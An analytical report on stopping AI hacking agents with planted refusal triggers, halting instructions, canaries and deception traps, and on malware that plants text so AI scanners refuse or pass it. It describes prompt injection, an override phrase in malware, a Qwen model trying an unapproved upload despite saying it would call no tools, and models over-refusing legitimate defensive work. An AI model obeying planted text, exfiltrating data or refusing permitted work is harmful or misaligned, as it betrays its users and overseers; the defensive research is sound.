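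Young's measurements are another reason to doubt that abliteration explains a ninefold difference. He found that a public stripped version of the same Qwen model scored within one point of the original on tests of general ability. Those tests are short, though, and an agent could answer single questions well but still fail during a half-hour attack. A tester could separate the possible causes by running the original and the stripped weights, equally compressed, with and without Blackfrost's instructions. If the stripped weights did as well as the original without the instructions, the instructions would be the likely cause.

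Other tests suggest that stripped models can be useful to attackers, at least for easier work. In *How good is Qwen 3.8 for cybersecurity*, Veiseh (2026) reports that his security company, MindFort, tested a stripped build of the same model. Running on a single graphics processor, it found 45 confirmed vulnerabilities for about $51, or $1.14 each. Most were minor, and Veiseh concludes that the model suits short runs better than attacks that chain several weaknesses. Taking over a cloud account usually requires such a chain, so his result is fairly consistent with Tracebit's.

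Shankar (2026), in *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, used about 100 agents running on open-weight models stripped of their refusals to attack his own online accounts. In five hours they got into three accounts through software vulnerabilities and two by guessing passwords, but not into his email, password manager or bank. This was one person's experiment, with no comparison against unmodified models, but it is good evidence that stripped models can do harm. Defenders therefore shouldn't treat 2.3% as the success rate of stripped models in general, because it comes from one fairly small model in one test account, and someone could soon strip a larger model.

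Shankar also found that an unmodified open-weight model took "quite a bit of convincing" to attack anything, even without a host's filter. Trained refusals may therefore still slow an attacker who runs a model locally but hasn't removed them.

### When obedience replaces refusal

AutoGuard, Lee and Park's system for finding text that stops agents on websites, provides fuller evidence that planted text can stop a stripped model. Lee and Park tested it on a stripped version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

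| Task | Attack succeeded, no planted text | Attack succeeded, AutoGuard | Model refused, AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal details | 88% | 0% | 96% |
| Scanning a site for weaknesses | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Writing divisive comments | 86% | 23% | 72% |

Without the text, the model refused at most 6% of requests in any task. With it, the model behaved almost as though its refusal training had been restored.

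Lee and Park's explanation is that the text works as a conditional instruction: if the task is of a certain kind, refuse. A model needs to recognise what it is doing and be able to follow instructions for this to work. Abliteration is meant to leave both abilities intact, because a model without them would be useless to an attacker. The abliterated model's reply may look exactly like a trained refusal, but the model produces it because it is following the planted text.

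The stripped Llama refused more often than GPT-5.1, which still had its safeguards, on all three tasks. The gap was widest on scanning for weaknesses, where GPT-5.1 refused only 37% of requests. So a model that has lost its refusals isn't necessarily harder to stop, as Schneier's reader suspected. The stripped Llama also wasn't among the five models that Lee and Park used to choose the text, so this is a better test of an unforeseen attacker than their main experiment. The test was still limited, because Llama 3.3 is an old model and the agent had to read only a few web pages.

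The wording of the instruction seems to matter a lot. Lee and Park also tested the five models with safeguards using a plain forged system message that told the model to refuse. Across 15 combinations of model and task, it lowered the attack success rate by more than ten points in only two. They report no result for the plain message on the stripped Llama, so it isn't clear whether that model would have obeyed almost any instruction or needed the one AutoGuard's search found. Tracebit's halting instruction was also forged, and it worked on both versions of Qwen. A defender would have to test each instruction on each model, as with refusal triggers.

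### Whether resistance to prompt injection would end this

A model stripped of its refusals may still obey planted text, but developers are trying to fix that flaw for everyone's benefit. If they succeed, people will strip refusals from the improved models too, and abliteration may leave the new resistance to planted text in place. Attackers would then have models that neither refuse nor obey planted text. This would matter less with a closed model, because the host's filter could still react to a forbidden subject.

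That will probably weaken planted instructions over time, but it is unlikely to make them useless soon. An attacking agent has to take direction from what it reads, such as a setup guide that leads it to the backup server or a script comment that shows where passwords are kept. Training a model to ignore obvious commands from strangers is easier than training it to tell a useful hint from a planted one. Blackfrost's instructions told the model to accept only the operator's authority, yet the forged instruction to halt stopped Tracebit's stripped agent, at least in the initial tests.

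Attackers can also protect their models from planted commands, for example with filters or a control program that keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. But even a model that rejects every planted command must decide which of the files and passwords it finds are real. A defender can exploit that with false information, which doesn't depend on the model refusing a request or obeying a command.

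### Traps that mislead the agent

Tracebit tested this approach in October 2026 by running 773 attacks with seven models and nine deceptive techniques, alone and combined. Because the baseline account already contained ordinary canaries, the comparison isolates the effect of the traps better than the July study did.

Several of the traps waste the agent's effort. One gives it encrypted files that are hard to crack, and another offers a slow recovery service that keeps it waiting and retrying. In one run with GLM 5.3, a decoy service supplied 825 pages made from the same six fragments. A trap called "grandstanding" is meant to get the agent to disclose its access and intentions. The simplest trap is a fake security test report that labels the account's real weaknesses as canaries, which is intended to make the agent avoid them.

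Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91%, which is the best case rather than an average, and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The added expense probably deters attackers less than that multiple suggests. If reaching one objective normally costs $3 in model fees, it would now cost $69, which would hardly trouble a ransomware group but could matter to someone attacking thousands of low-value targets.

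Delaying an attacker helps the defender more than making the attack more expensive, but delay is harder to measure. With all nine traps in place, GPT-6 Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives. But Tracebit points out that running time includes whatever the agent did after reaching an objective. An agent could steal the customer database in the first five minutes and spend the next hour on decoys.

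The average time to a first objective leaves out runs that never reached one. When Tracebit tested one trap on GPT-5.6 Cyber, six of the ten runs failed, so the average covered only the other four. A defender would learn more from the share of runs that reached an objective within a fixed time, such as five minutes.

The traps did not slow every model. The fake report alone lowered the number of successful runs with GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, and some of these agents gave up while exploitable targets remained untouched. But Astra reached its first objective sooner with the report than without it, possibly because the report lists real weaknesses and an agent that doesn't believe the labels can use it to find them. Astra, GLM and Claude Opus still reached objectives in some runs with all nine traps.

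This makes the fake report risky to use against the strongest models. The report also requires the defender to know where the weaknesses are, and a company that knows about a weakness should normally fix it. The report therefore makes most sense for weaknesses that will take weeks to repair.

In November, Tracebit tried all nine traps on agents using a modified copy of ARTEX. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with both.

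| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
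| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

GLM-5.3 accounts for nearly half the successes. It is also the most worrying model on the list for defences that rely on refusal, because anyone can download it and a start-up already sells a version with the refusals removed. But its successful runs typically took 45 minutes, long enough for a person to act on an alert that arrived in the third minute. The single successful run with GPT-5.6 Cyber left much less time to respond.

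Tracebit does not list any stripped models among those in the October or November tests. The October results are still relevant because Tracebit excluded runs that ended in refusals or host blocks, so it measured agents that kept going. But a stripped model might react differently to a trap. The study of abliterated models' decisions described earlier found that these models were more optimistic than the originals, which could make them more likely to ignore a warning that a target is a decoy.

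### Controls that do not depend on the model

Defences based on refusal, obedience or deception all depend on how a model responds to text. Other controls act on what the agent tries to do. When an agent requests a file from a cloud service, the service checks whether the agent's credentials allow it. The same credentials give the same result whether the request comes from a model with safeguards, a model whose safeguards have been removed, or a person.

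Narrow permissions are the most valuable of these controls because they reduce *L*, the damage from an uninterrupted attack. A program that only uploads files shouldn't be able to read the company's passwords, and very few identities should be able to grant permissions to themselves or others. An agent often takes over an account by finding one identity that has slightly more power than it needs, then using that identity to reach another. Removing an unnecessary permission may close several of these routes. A software flaw can still let an agent bypass permission checks, so the company also has to keep its systems patched. Shankar's agents broke into five accounts, three of them through software vulnerabilities.

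Short-lived credentials help in a more limited way. If a key expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in last month's backup can't use it. But an agent that steals a fresh key may not need an hour. According to Tracebit, agents can fully compromise its most complex test environment in 15 to 20 minutes when it contains no deception. Expiry won't stop an attack that fast. The stolen key won't work the next day, but the agent may have created a new one by then.

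Isolation limits what an agent can reach from the system it has entered, and where it can send what it finds. *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (Owen, 2026) describes a Qwen3.8 model that the AI company Cohere was running itself. During a security task, the model tried to upload a file to a storage service in Beijing, although it had written in its reasoning that it would call no tools. Cohere's isolated environment blocked the upload. Cohere couldn't tell whether the cause was a deliberate backdoor or an accident of training, but the block didn't depend on knowing the cause. The same kind of block on a company's servers would stop an intruder's agent from sending stolen files to an unapproved address.

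Canaries provide the alert, and a stripped model is as likely to touch one as any other model that searches widely. They also make the alert easy to act on. In one intrusion Google investigated, an agent using ARTEX produced 240 log events while trying to get from a database to the server behind it. Tracebit notes that a canary alert shows which identity touched the decoy, so a responder knows where to start.

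The response has to be fast, because canaries gave defenders only about eight minutes' head start in Tracebit's earlier tests. A company can connect the alert to a program that blocks the identity immediately. Disabling the stolen key isn't always enough, because the agent may have used it to open other sessions or create new credentials that can keep working. The program should block everything the identity has opened or created, and someone should then replace any password the identity could have read.

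### A layered example

Suppose an attacker steals a key from a software company's build server and gives it to an agent running a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The company has limited the key to the build files, two real secrets and a canary. The key expires after an hour and can't access the customer data, which is in a separate account. The canary contains a refusal trigger and an instruction to halt.

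The agent reads the canary after 2 minutes and 43 seconds, the median for GLM-5.3 in the ARTEX test. It ignores both pieces of text and continues. But reading the canary also triggers the company's containment program, which blocks the key and its sessions within a minute, so the agent has less than four minutes in the account. It may have copied the two secrets or altered a build file, so an engineer has to replace the secrets and check recent builds, but it did not reach the customer data.

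If the company had no containment program and its engineer took half an hour to respond, the outcome would depend on how the rest of the account was set up. If it resembled Tracebit's undefended test environment, the agent could have taken over everything before the engineer logged in. If the agent had narrow permissions, or traps delayed it as long as they delayed GLM-5.3, the engineer would have a reasonable chance of responding in time.

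Some invented figures show how much the layers contribute. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $1 million with no controls, and narrow permissions and isolation reduce that to $200,000. In 40% of attacks, the stolen key has already expired. In the remaining 60%, the agent reads the canary before doing serious damage 95% of the time, which is close to the rate Tracebit found in runs that reached administrator access. Containment then works in 90% of those cases. The expected loss per attempted attack is

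$200,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = $17,400

If the attacker's model also stops for the planted text 90% of the time, the text can rescue most of the cases in which containment fails:

| Company's defences | Planted text stops the model 90% of the time | Model ignores planted text |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Planted text only | $145,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Other controls only | $17,400 | $17,400 |
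| Other controls and planted text | $7,140 | $17,400 |

For the company with all the controls, the planted text is a cheap addition that saves about $10,000 per attack when it works. If attackers switch to a model that ignores the text, that company loses only this saving, but the expected loss of a company with only the planted text would rise by $855,000.

The calculation assumes that containment and planted text fail independently once the agent has read the canary. Neither works if the agent never reads a canary. In the bottom-left case, attacks that miss the canary account for 84% of the remaining loss, so the company would gain more by adding canaries than by improving the text in the existing one.

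## Checking what else the trigger stops

A company with other controls can add planted text with little trouble only if the text doesn't disrupt the company's own work. A refusal trigger can stop any susceptible model that reads it, whoever is using the model. A maintenance agent searching stored secrets for expired passwords could open the decoy, and a customer's shopping assistant could read text hidden in a web page.

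Incident responders' AI tools are especially at risk of being stopped by the trigger. After a canary alert, a responder may ask an AI assistant to work out what the intruder read. The assistant could open the decoy, or a record of the attack that includes the decoy's text, and stop when the company needs it most. Asking again may not help if the text is still in the conversation.

Tracebit's selection method adds to the risk. Its fuzzer screened candidate strings on an agent doing routine maintenance, so the process behind Tracebit's published strings favoured text that could stop a harmless agent.

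### AutoGuard's effect on ordinary agents

Lee and Park measured this kind of harm for AutoGuard, which cut attack success sharply in their main tests. They put its text in the websites of WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, and had GPT-4o attempt the tasks. They then had a language model reword the text so that it would not stop legitimate agents.

| Misuse the planted text was written to stop | Ordinary tasks completed, original text | Ordinary tasks completed, reworded text |
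|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal details | 5% | 16% |
| Writing divisive comments | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Scanning a site for weaknesses | 5% | 15% |

Without any planted text, GPT-4o's official score is 13.1%, so the original wording reduced its successes by about two-thirds. With each of the reworded versions, the agent scored slightly above 13.1%. The planted text is unlikely to have improved the agent, so the increase is probably due to chance or a difference in the setup.

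The gentler wording also stopped fewer attacks. Across five models and three kinds of misuse, the average refusal rate fell from 80.9% to 71.9%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed the most, with refusals falling from 97% to 46% for scanning and from 94% to 63% for collecting personal details. Refusal rates for collecting personal details also fell by about 25 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but hardly changed for GPT-5.1. Grok 4.1 Fast's refusals to write divisive comments rose from 65% to 81%.

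Lee and Park conclude that stopping attackers and sparing legitimate agents are inherently conflicting aims. Their results show the drawback of one rewording, which doesn't establish an inherent conflict. AutoGuard's search rewarded text for stopping attacks but didn't penalise it for stopping ordinary work, and the rewording came after the search. A search that scored candidates on both aims might find a better compromise. Lee and Park also report only refusals for the new wording, so its effect on attack success is unknown.

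They prefer to keep the stronger text and plant it only on sensitive pages, such as member directories and administration panels. Most visitors' assistants would then be unaffected, but the text would still stop an assistant that a member uses to look up a colleague.

### Limiting the damage

Careful placement can make the trigger less likely to stop ordinary agents. Tracebit argues that an attacking agent is likely to list and read every secret, whereas an agent fixing a fault needs one particular secret. But Tracebit also points out that the trigger has to be somewhere an attacker would look during normal exploration. A decoy that no legitimate agent could find would probably be hard for an attacker to find too.

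The argument also fails for legitimate agents that read widely, such as those that audit permissions, move data between systems or search for exposed passwords. A defender can find out how common such reads are by first leaving an ordinary canary in the location for a few weeks. If the company's own agents keep setting it off, it's a poor location for a trigger.

A company can also deny its own agents permission to read the decoy. An attempt to read it could still raise an alert, but the decoy would not halt an intruder using one of those agents' stolen credentials, because the intruder would never receive the text.

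Tracebit also suggests that a company plant only triggers aimed at models it doesn't use. A company that relies on Claude could leave out the biological text and plant the Chinese political text. But it would then have no trigger for an attacker using Claude, and Claude Opus was the most successful attacking model in Tracebit's undefended account. The approach is also unsuitable for public websites, whose visitors may use any assistant.

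The trigger text may also alarm people. Encoding it in Base64 may hide it from staff, but not from the company's AI agents. The company should tell its incident responders where the triggers are and what a sudden refusal might mean. It should keep any list of the triggers' locations out of the systems it is defending, since an intruder could use the list to avoid the decoys.

The remaining disruption can cancel the benefit of the planted text if it happens often enough. In the earlier layered example, the text saved a company with good controls about $10,000 per attack. If that company expects one attack every ten years, the text is worth about $1,000 a year. If each stopped maintenance job costs $20 of an engineer's time, 50 stopped jobs a year would cancel that benefit, and a single stoppage during a real intrusion could cost far more.

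### Malware that uses the same method

Malware authors planted text for AI models before Tracebit did. Many companies now have a language model check software packages before installing them. Some attackers have started adding text meant to persuade the model that a file is safe, while others try to make it refuse to analyse the file so that it gives no verdict.

| Malware | Made public | Aim of the planted text | Reported result |
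|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet prototype | June 2025 | Clean verdict | Failed against two OpenAI models |
| Fake code-checking package | December 2025 | Clean verdict | A scanner flagged the text itself |
| Hades | June 2026 | Refusal | No test on named models |
| Shai-Hulud sample | June 2026 | Refusal | Stopped Claude, and Gemini in one setup |
| macOS.Gaslight | June 2026 | Abandoned, shortened or refused analysis | No test on named models |

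Attempts to make a model report malware as clean look fairly weak. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, malware containing an instruction to forget earlier orders and report that there was no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored it.

The fake package contained a claim that its code was legitimate and already tested. Koi Security caught the package because of that claim, having trained its scanner to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools. According to The Hacker News (2025), people had downloaded the package 18,988 times since February 2024.

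By June 2026, some malware authors were trying to make AI models refuse to analyse their code. SC Media reports that the security firm Socket found Hades, a program that steals passwords and keys, in Python packages aimed partly at biology researchers. Its code opens with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical account of the same trick. The text is inside a comment, which the computer skips, so the malware runs normally. Conventional detection rules also still work. The trick mainly threatens companies that show a file to a language model before doing anything else.

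Socket also describes a package that combines comments meant to trigger safeguards with prompt injection and large amounts of distracting text. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware of that name, which it links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about crashes, full disks and expired sessions. Some of these might make a model give up because its tools appear to have failed, which would not be a safety refusal. SentinelLABS also reports that leaked Shai-Hulud code contained Anthropic's test string, apparently to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

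The best evidence that such text can work comes from *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen's team at the security firm JFrog gave several models a Shai-Hulud file that began with text about classified weapons documents. They tested chat services, APIs, a coding agent and a locally run model. Claude was blocked in every setup. Gemini was blocked only through the API, and its chat service identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

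In the blocked cases, the model had often begun a correct analysis before a separate safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. Cohen saw it mention the suspicious code and even the planted text. The filter was therefore the main obstacle, and a more capable model behind it might not have done any better.

Malware authors also have an easier task than defenders who plant triggers. A scanner usually reads a suspicious file near the start of a conversation, so the forbidden text makes up a large part of what the model sees. A defender's trigger has to work in the middle of a long attack.

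A scanner's owner can remove most of the malware author's advantage by never counting a refusal as a pass. Cohen recommends sending a refused file to conventional analysis, an isolated test machine or a person. He also recommends treating text written to manipulate a scanner as evidence against the file. With those rules, planting a refusal trigger may only draw attention to the malware.

Defenders could also analyse suspicious files with a stripped model, which would be much less likely to refuse. But it might still obey a planted instruction to declare the file safe, so defenders would need to run the same conventional checks alongside it.

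### Code designed to provoke refusal

Software companies may have a legitimate reason to make AI tools refuse, such as protecting their code from copying. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose. The system changes a program's text without changing what the program does, for example by renaming functions after weapons, adding warnings about dangerous content, or inserting insecure code that never runs.

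Acoda has eight such methods and chooses among them with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and combines their features. It applies each method to the program, asks three small coding models to undo the changes, and scores the results, giving refusals the highest score. It then adds more methods to the best 15% of versions until each final version combines three.

Rao and colleagues tested 100 Python programs and compared Acoda's choices with random ones:

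| Model | Refused, random methods | Refused, Acoda | Refused or gave faulty code, random methods | Refused or gave faulty code, Acoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 26% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21% | 84% | 73% | 98% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 0% | 0% | 62% | 50% |

Acoda did worse than random choice on CodeGemma because it favoured changes that provoke refusal, and CodeGemma never refused. This is a small example of the risk of relying on refusal without knowing which model the reader will use. A mixture with more misleading changes would have worked better against CodeGemma.

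The refusal figures may also include other kinds of failure. Rao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the model said the task was too difficult. Some of the planted comments directly ordered the model to stop, and a model that obeyed one would look the same as a model that refused because of its safety training.

Acoda's changes also worked on several models that it had not used in its search. GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases. The larger open-weight models usually did better than the small ones, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised a planted piece of insecure code and removed it. Anyone can do some of this cleaning before a model sees the program. Deleting the comments, for instance, could weaken the defence considerably, because the final versions all relied partly on warning comments.

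### Refusals that defenders already face

AI models sometimes refuse to help security staff even when nobody has planted a trigger. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

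| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, so the rate of outright refusal was lower than the rate they reported. All three models date from 2024, but newer models can also have strict safeguards on hacking, as Tracebit found with Fable 5.

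Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Avoiding those words might not prevent many refusals, though. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning could tell which was refused about 83% of the time. A classifier that used only whether a prompt contained such words or claimed authorisation was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

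Saying that the work was authorised didn't help either. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may mention it more often when a request is sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate for prompts that had originally mentioned authorisation fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from retrying refused prompts, but the results suggest that the models treated a claim of permission as suspicious.

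A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but an agent may fail without anyone noticing, or report a job as complete when it isn't. An agent that had to analyse malware and then secure the affected system would meet at least one refusal 63% of the time (1 − 0.657 × 0.562), if refusals were independent and occurred at the rates above. Planted triggers would add to this problem for a defender using a standard model, while an attacker with a stripped model would avoid much of it.

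### Why fixing one use may break the other

A company might use Claude to scan software packages and also plant biological text in its password store as a decoy. It would want Claude's safeguards to ignore forbidden text in a malicious package but react to similar text in the decoy. Anthropic could help Claude scan such packages in a way that stops the decoy from working.

| Possible change | Effect on malware's trigger | Effect on the defender's trigger |
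|---|---|---|
| The host's filter ignores forbidden subjects in files and tool output | Stops working, unless the model itself refuses | Stops working, unless the model itself refuses |
| The host exempts approved security firms from the filter | Stops working against those firms | Still works against attackers without an exemption |
| The scanner's owner sends refused files to other tools | Causes only a delay | No change |

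The first change would help the largest number of legitimate users, including companies whose maintenance agents read a trigger by accident. Developers may also like it, because scanner companies pay for the models and can complain when a filter blocks their work, while a defender who relies on an attacker's model to refuse is often not a customer.

An exemption would preserve more of the defender's protection, but it would have to cover the subject of the text the malware author planted. Tracebit's exemption for hacking didn't cover biological text. A developer would be understandably reluctant to relax its biological safeguards for every firm that analyses malware. It could offer a narrower exemption, such as one that lets the model read the text and describe the malware but still blocks help with weapons. Small companies without an exemption wouldn't benefit.

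The third change does the least harm to the triggers that defenders plant, because it doesn't alter the model or the host's filter. Any company can make it now. Attackers can build similar workarounds into their agents, but they could think of the idea without seeing it in malware scanners.

### Whether a model could tell the two apart

The forbidden text alone can't show who planted it. Tracebit has published its strings, so a malware author could copy one into a malicious package word for word. A model would have to use other information, such as whether it is explaining a suspicious file or collecting passwords from someone's cloud account.

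That often suffices to separate malware analysis from an attack. But a model that could reliably recognise an attack could refuse before it reached the decoy, so the defender wouldn't need text about biological weapons. Such text is useful mainly because models and filters sometimes react to a subject without accounting for the situation. Better judgement would therefore help malware analysts but weaken this kind of trigger, even if it made the models safer overall.

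Separating an attacker from the company's own security tester is harder. Both may list the same secrets and run the same commands, but only the tester has the owner's permission. An attacker can falsely claim permission in the agent's instructions. The competition results suggest that models from 2024 handled claims of permission badly, since honest defenders who mentioned permission met more refusals.

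A trigger about permission, such as Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' planted note forbidding security tests, might still work on models with better judgement when a trigger on an unrelated subject would not. The same note in a malware file would give an analyst's model no good reason to stop, because the malware's author has no authority over the analyst. A capable model could, in principle, respect the note in the first case and ignore it in the second.

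The attacker could still tell the agent in advance that the test is authorised and that any such notes are part of it. Models trained to trust their user's instructions over text they find would tend to believe the attacker. The company's own tester might need to give an agent the same instruction, so a model that always rejected it would also stop legitimate tests.

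## Keeping the defence working when developers change their models

A trigger that passes its tests today may fail next month if a developer releases a new model or adjusts a filter. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's reserved test string for Claude, which stopped working a few months after it became widely known.

### The rise and fall of Anthropic's test string

Anthropic's customers used the string to test how their software handled a refusal, which can arrive after the software has displayed half a sentence. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that the string let them do this without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. In September 2025, Anthropic told customers in its guide that "you can use this special test string as your prompt", but didn't offer the string as a way for website owners to keep Claude out.

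But Claude could also stop when the string appeared in something it was reading. By January 2026, morattisec was warning on a social network for security specialists that Claude would apparently stop if someone gave it a link to the string's own documentation page and asked what it was. *of agents and refusals* (2026), an entry on a personal website dated 13 February, describes the string as having "made the rounds" a couple of days earlier. Aphyr, a blogger fed up with AI-generated spam, added the string to every page of a blog so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one of those pages.

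Wikipedia editors used the string in March against an AI agent that was writing articles, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts. The agent stopped posting, and an editor blocked its account. When the agent reappeared on its talk page days later, another editor tried the string again, without effect. The agent's operator had since changed its code. According to the agent's own blog, clawtom, the new code replaced the string before Claude could read it. An editor who saw only the second attempt might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had disabled the string.

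Anthropic did disable it soon afterwards. Frichette reports that it no longer worked as of May 2026, so the change probably came between early March and May. The version of Anthropic's guide *Streaming refusals* that was online in May no longer contained the string and didn't mention its removal. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced or explained the change.

Anthropic had good reasons to make the change. Anyone who could get the string in front of someone else's Claude could interrupt that person's work. Frichette gives the example of software that sorts support tickets. One poisoned ticket could halt it for as long as the software kept resending the same history. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes an automated audit that ends before any check has run because the document under review contains the string. If the software treats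 the end of the reply as the end of the audit, nobody learns that the checks never happened. In the Wikipedia agent's case, finding the cause took twelve hours. The session produced no error, and the logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong.

### Why the EICAR file has lasted longer

The EICAR file, a harmless file for testing antivirus scanners, has worked for decades. Many antivirus makers agreed to detect it as though it were a virus, so no single company can end the arrangement, whereas Anthropic alone decided what its string did. A scanner that detects the EICAR file can also set it aside and carry on, while Anthropic's string ended the whole session. As clawtom points out, people run the EICAR file on their own scanners, whereas the string on the talk page came from someone who wanted to stop another person's agent.

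Text on a forbidden subject may keep triggering refusals for longer than the test string did. Anthropic had little reason to keep that string working for outsiders, but it has strong reasons to keep refusing to help with biological weapons. It can still change how its safeguards decide that a passage is dangerous, and what happens next.

### Ordinary changes that can break a trigger

New models are the most visible change. Tracebit's July results for Claude come from Opus 4.8, and by October Anthropic had also released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 have successors too. Tracebit promises to publish new strings as it tests more models, but a defender who copied the July strings and never checked for updates has evidence only about the older models.

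Developers also try to reduce mistaken refusals, sometimes without changing a model's name. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change made on 7 August 2026 to a filter that had been sending biology questions to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the filter did this about 85% less often after the change. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests to AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

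This matters to defenders because biological text was what stopped Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Tracebit's test. Anthropic's examples of questions that should now get through are harmless, such as how to interpret a lab result. A passage about dangerous pathogens may still cause a refusal, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that biological triggers now fail 85% of the time. But Tracebit deliberately chose text mild enough to store in its own systems. Such text is probably closer to the refusal boundary than an outright request for a weapon, so a small adjustment is more likely to let it through.

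A developer can also leave a filter alone and change what happens after it flags a request. In May, Anthropic suggested in its guide that customers who often met refusals on two of its models try a smaller one. In June, it announced that flagged requests to Fable 5 would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for hacking or biology already did (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). By November, Anthropic was recommending that customers set up automatic retries on another Claude model, and its refusal notices named the policy category involved. An attacker could use that notice to work out what kind of text had stopped the agent.

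If an agent automatically retries on a fallback model after a refusal, the trigger has to stop both models. If it stops the first model in 95% of cases and the fallback in 60% of those, the chance that reading the trigger stops the agent for good (*s*) is only 57%.

Developers may also change their filters to treat tool output differently from a user's request. In the online discussion *Blocking Claude*, a reader suggested that Anthropic could ignore the test string when it arrived in the result of a tool. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but it would have stopped the string from working against most agents while keeping it useful to programmers. A filter that ignored forbidden subjects in tool output would hurt defenders in the same way as the filter change that would help malware scanners. Formatting can also matter. Aphyr found that Claude ignored the string in an ordinary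 paragraph of a web page and stopped only when the page marked it as computer code.

Two hosts can offer the same model with different safety arrangements. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, one of Amazon's services did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which restricted who could get an exemption there. This is a reason to test each host separately, though it doesn't show that a trigger would behave differently on that service.

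### Exemptions for vetted users

Developers increasingly relax their safeguards for security professionals whose identity they have checked. Approved users of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber meet fewer refusals from its classifiers. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
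| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems and development of attack tools | Organisations |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, after a review with the US government |

An exemption can quickly change what a model refuses. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning. The company had approved the researcher by the afternoon, without changing the model.

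These exemptions mainly threaten triggers about hacking, since the exemptions don't permit work on biological weapons. To use one, an intruder would also have to deceive Anthropic's reviewers or take over an approved account. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, which makes stolen keys less useful, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level will no longer allow keys.

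A defender may need an exemption from Anthropic to run a test attack, as Tracebit did. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an exemption at any time, so a defender may be unable to repeat a test that worked a few months earlier.

### How a better refusal policy could weaken a trigger

Developers may also redraw the boundary of what their models refuse because the current one works badly. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give an example in which three leading models refused one request and carried out another that asked for exactly the same actions. Only the introduction differed. Attackers can lie in an introduction, so the paper proposes judging the technical content of a request by five properties:

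| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the model would supply |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest defenders make such requests |

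Looking for common weaknesses in a company's private code contributes little to an attack. Writing a program to exploit them contributes much more, and finding other vulnerable systems and running the program against them completes most of the attack. Linder and colleagues developed these categories with security specialists, who labelled sample requests without considering their stated purpose. The framework lets each developer decide how to weigh the properties, so two developers that adopted it could still refuse different requests.

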